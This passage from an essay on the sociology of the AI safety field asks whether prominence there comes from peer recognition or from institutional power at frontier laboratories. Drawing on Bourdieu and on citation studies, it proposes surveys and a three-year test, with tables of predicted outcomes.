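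The sample also leaves out METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Truthful AI, government institutes and every university outside the United States. It can't show how laboratories compare with non-profits, although that comparison would be the most natural test of whether somebody can become prominent in AI safety without a frontier model. Strauss and colleagues compared each laboratory with each university separately, so their main finding doesn't show whether the three laboratories had more safety citations than the six universities combined.

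Besides talent and famous names, the companies' lead in citations may reflect information that others lack. Strauss and colleagues give as examples users' conversations with the models, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. In academic partnerships, companies typically restrict access and require their approval before publication. A company researcher can write a paper that no outsider could, and other researchers may cite it because it is the only evidence available.

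### Awards, mentors and career surveys

No known study has used conference awards, programme mentors, the jobs alumni take or surveys of career preference to separate the two kinds of capital in AI safety, though each could add to these counts. As a result, there is no reliable count by employer to compare with the figures on papers.

| Indicator | What it would mostly show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
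| Conference awards | Peer recognition | Someone has to decide which winning papers are about safety, and judges may know who wrote them |
| Programme mentors | Both kinds of capital | Peers choose the mentors, but mentors control who gets in |
| Jobs that alumni take | Institutional power, since employers decide whom to hire | A graduate may have had only one offer |
| Career surveys | How attractive an employer is | People want jobs for many reasons besides prestige |

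MATS's mentors are a little like the members of Bourdieu's examination juries, because they choose the fellows. Counting how many mentors work at frontier laboratories would show how far laboratories influence entry to the field, but not whether fellows admired those mentors more than the others.

Career surveys are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose 60 out of 100 students say they would most like to work at a frontier laboratory. Some want the salary. Some think they could do more there to prevent a disaster, and would go even if all their friends disapproved. Others want to study models they can't access anywhere else. None of these reasons implies that they think more highly of laboratory researchers than of other people.

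A better survey would ask each student to choose between pairs of invented jobs, with salary, model access, freedom to publish, expected effect on safety and control over compute varied at random. If students would accept £20,000 less for an otherwise identical job with a compute budget, that difference would indicate how much they value that kind of power. The survey would still measure what students want for themselves, so the researchers would have to ask separately whom the students admire.

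Ability and publicity are harder to deal with, because they affect people's reputations as well as their choices. Laboratories hire able people, but they also have press offices and large audiences, so more people will hear about a laboratory's paper than about an equally good one from Bonn. A survey can at least ask respondents whether they have read the work of the people they name. If most of those who praise a team leader have only seen her name in announcements, her standing probably comes more from publicity than from peer recognition.

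### A feasible test

A small group of social scientists could test these explanations in about three years, using mostly public information. They would need to treat prestige as esteem still to be explained, rather than define it as whatever peers grant. They would begin by listing several hundred people who had, for example, written two safety papers, led a safety team, sat on a grant panel or built a widely used safety tool. Nominations from all kinds of employers would help them find people who publish little.

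Researchers would then make two records for each person, with no item appearing in both. The record of contributions would include papers, tools and successful replications by independent teams. The record of posts would cover hiring, grants, control of compute and any say over a model's release, with start and end dates. Job titles alone wouldn't be enough. Bourdieu did not use the title of laboratory director to select people, because he often couldn't tell whether someone ran a real research team or had the title automatically as a professor. He also couldn't always record how long people had held a position, or whether they chaired a committee or only sat on it. Interviews with current and former staff could show whether a "head of alignment" decides how to use a compute budget or only asks for one.

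Next, the social scientists would ask a random sample of people on the list a specific question about whose judgement they trust, such as "If you had doubts about a new test for deception, whose opinion would you want?" Respondents shouldn't be able to name their own colleagues. A separate question would ask who could most help or harm their careers. If the same names came up in both sets of answers, that might mean that power brings trust, or that employers promote trustworthy people. The dates in the record of posts would help to tell which.

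Bourdieu strongly disliked studies that select people by reputation. He thought the worst were snowball samples, in which the first few people name others, who name others in turn, because the choice of the first few largely determines who is included. The method also favours people whose power lies in being well known. The test avoids most of this problem by fixing the list in advance and treating reputation only as an outcome to explain, but people on the list will still find it easier to think of famous names.

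The last part would track citations to papers that people had published well before they changed posts, and compare them with citations to papers matched the way Azoulay, Stuart and Wang matched theirs. Suppose a group of researchers become team leaders, and citations to their old papers rise from 100 to 130 a month while citations to the matched papers rise from 100 to 120. The promotion is associated with 10 extra citations a month, about 8 per cent more than expected. The social scientists should count citations from the researchers' own laboratories separately, because people may cite their new boss for reasons that have little to do with the wider field.

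Promotions inside a laboratory would be more informative than moves into one. A researcher who joins Anthropic from a university gets a famous employer, a higher salary, better model access and perhaps a team all at once. If she is later promoted, her employer stays the same and her model access may not change much, but she gains control over other people's work. If outsiders then begin to trust her more without a new contribution from her, power is a more likely reason. It would also be useful to track trust in leaders who give up that control but stay on as researchers, and in their successors.

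The social scientists should publish their predictions before they see the results.

| | Favours peer recognition | Favours institutional power | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is trusted | People with the strongest independent contributions, whatever their posts | People with the most powerful posts, even when their contributions are ordinary | People who are well publicised, well liked or known to share the respondent's views |
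| Old papers after a promotion | No change beyond that in matched papers | A clear rise, including in citations from other employers | A similar rise for colleagues at the laboratory who weren't promoted |
| After a leader steps down | Trust and citations hold up | Both fall, and trust in the successor rises | Changes follow news coverage, whoever holds the post |

The results might well be mixed. Young researchers looking for jobs might defer to people with power while established professors do not. Institutional posts might also affect who gets cited without affecting who is trusted, for example if people cite a newly promoted leader to please her but still think she is wrong.

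The biggest practical problem is the small number of promotions. Azoulay's group studied 424 newly appointed investigators and found an average effect of only 12 per cent. With 50 promoted safety researchers, the margin of error would be about three times as wide if their citations varied to a similar degree. The test could detect a very large effect of power on citations but could easily miss one as small as the effect in biology. Finding no change would rule out the stronger claims about laboratory leaders but not the weaker ones.
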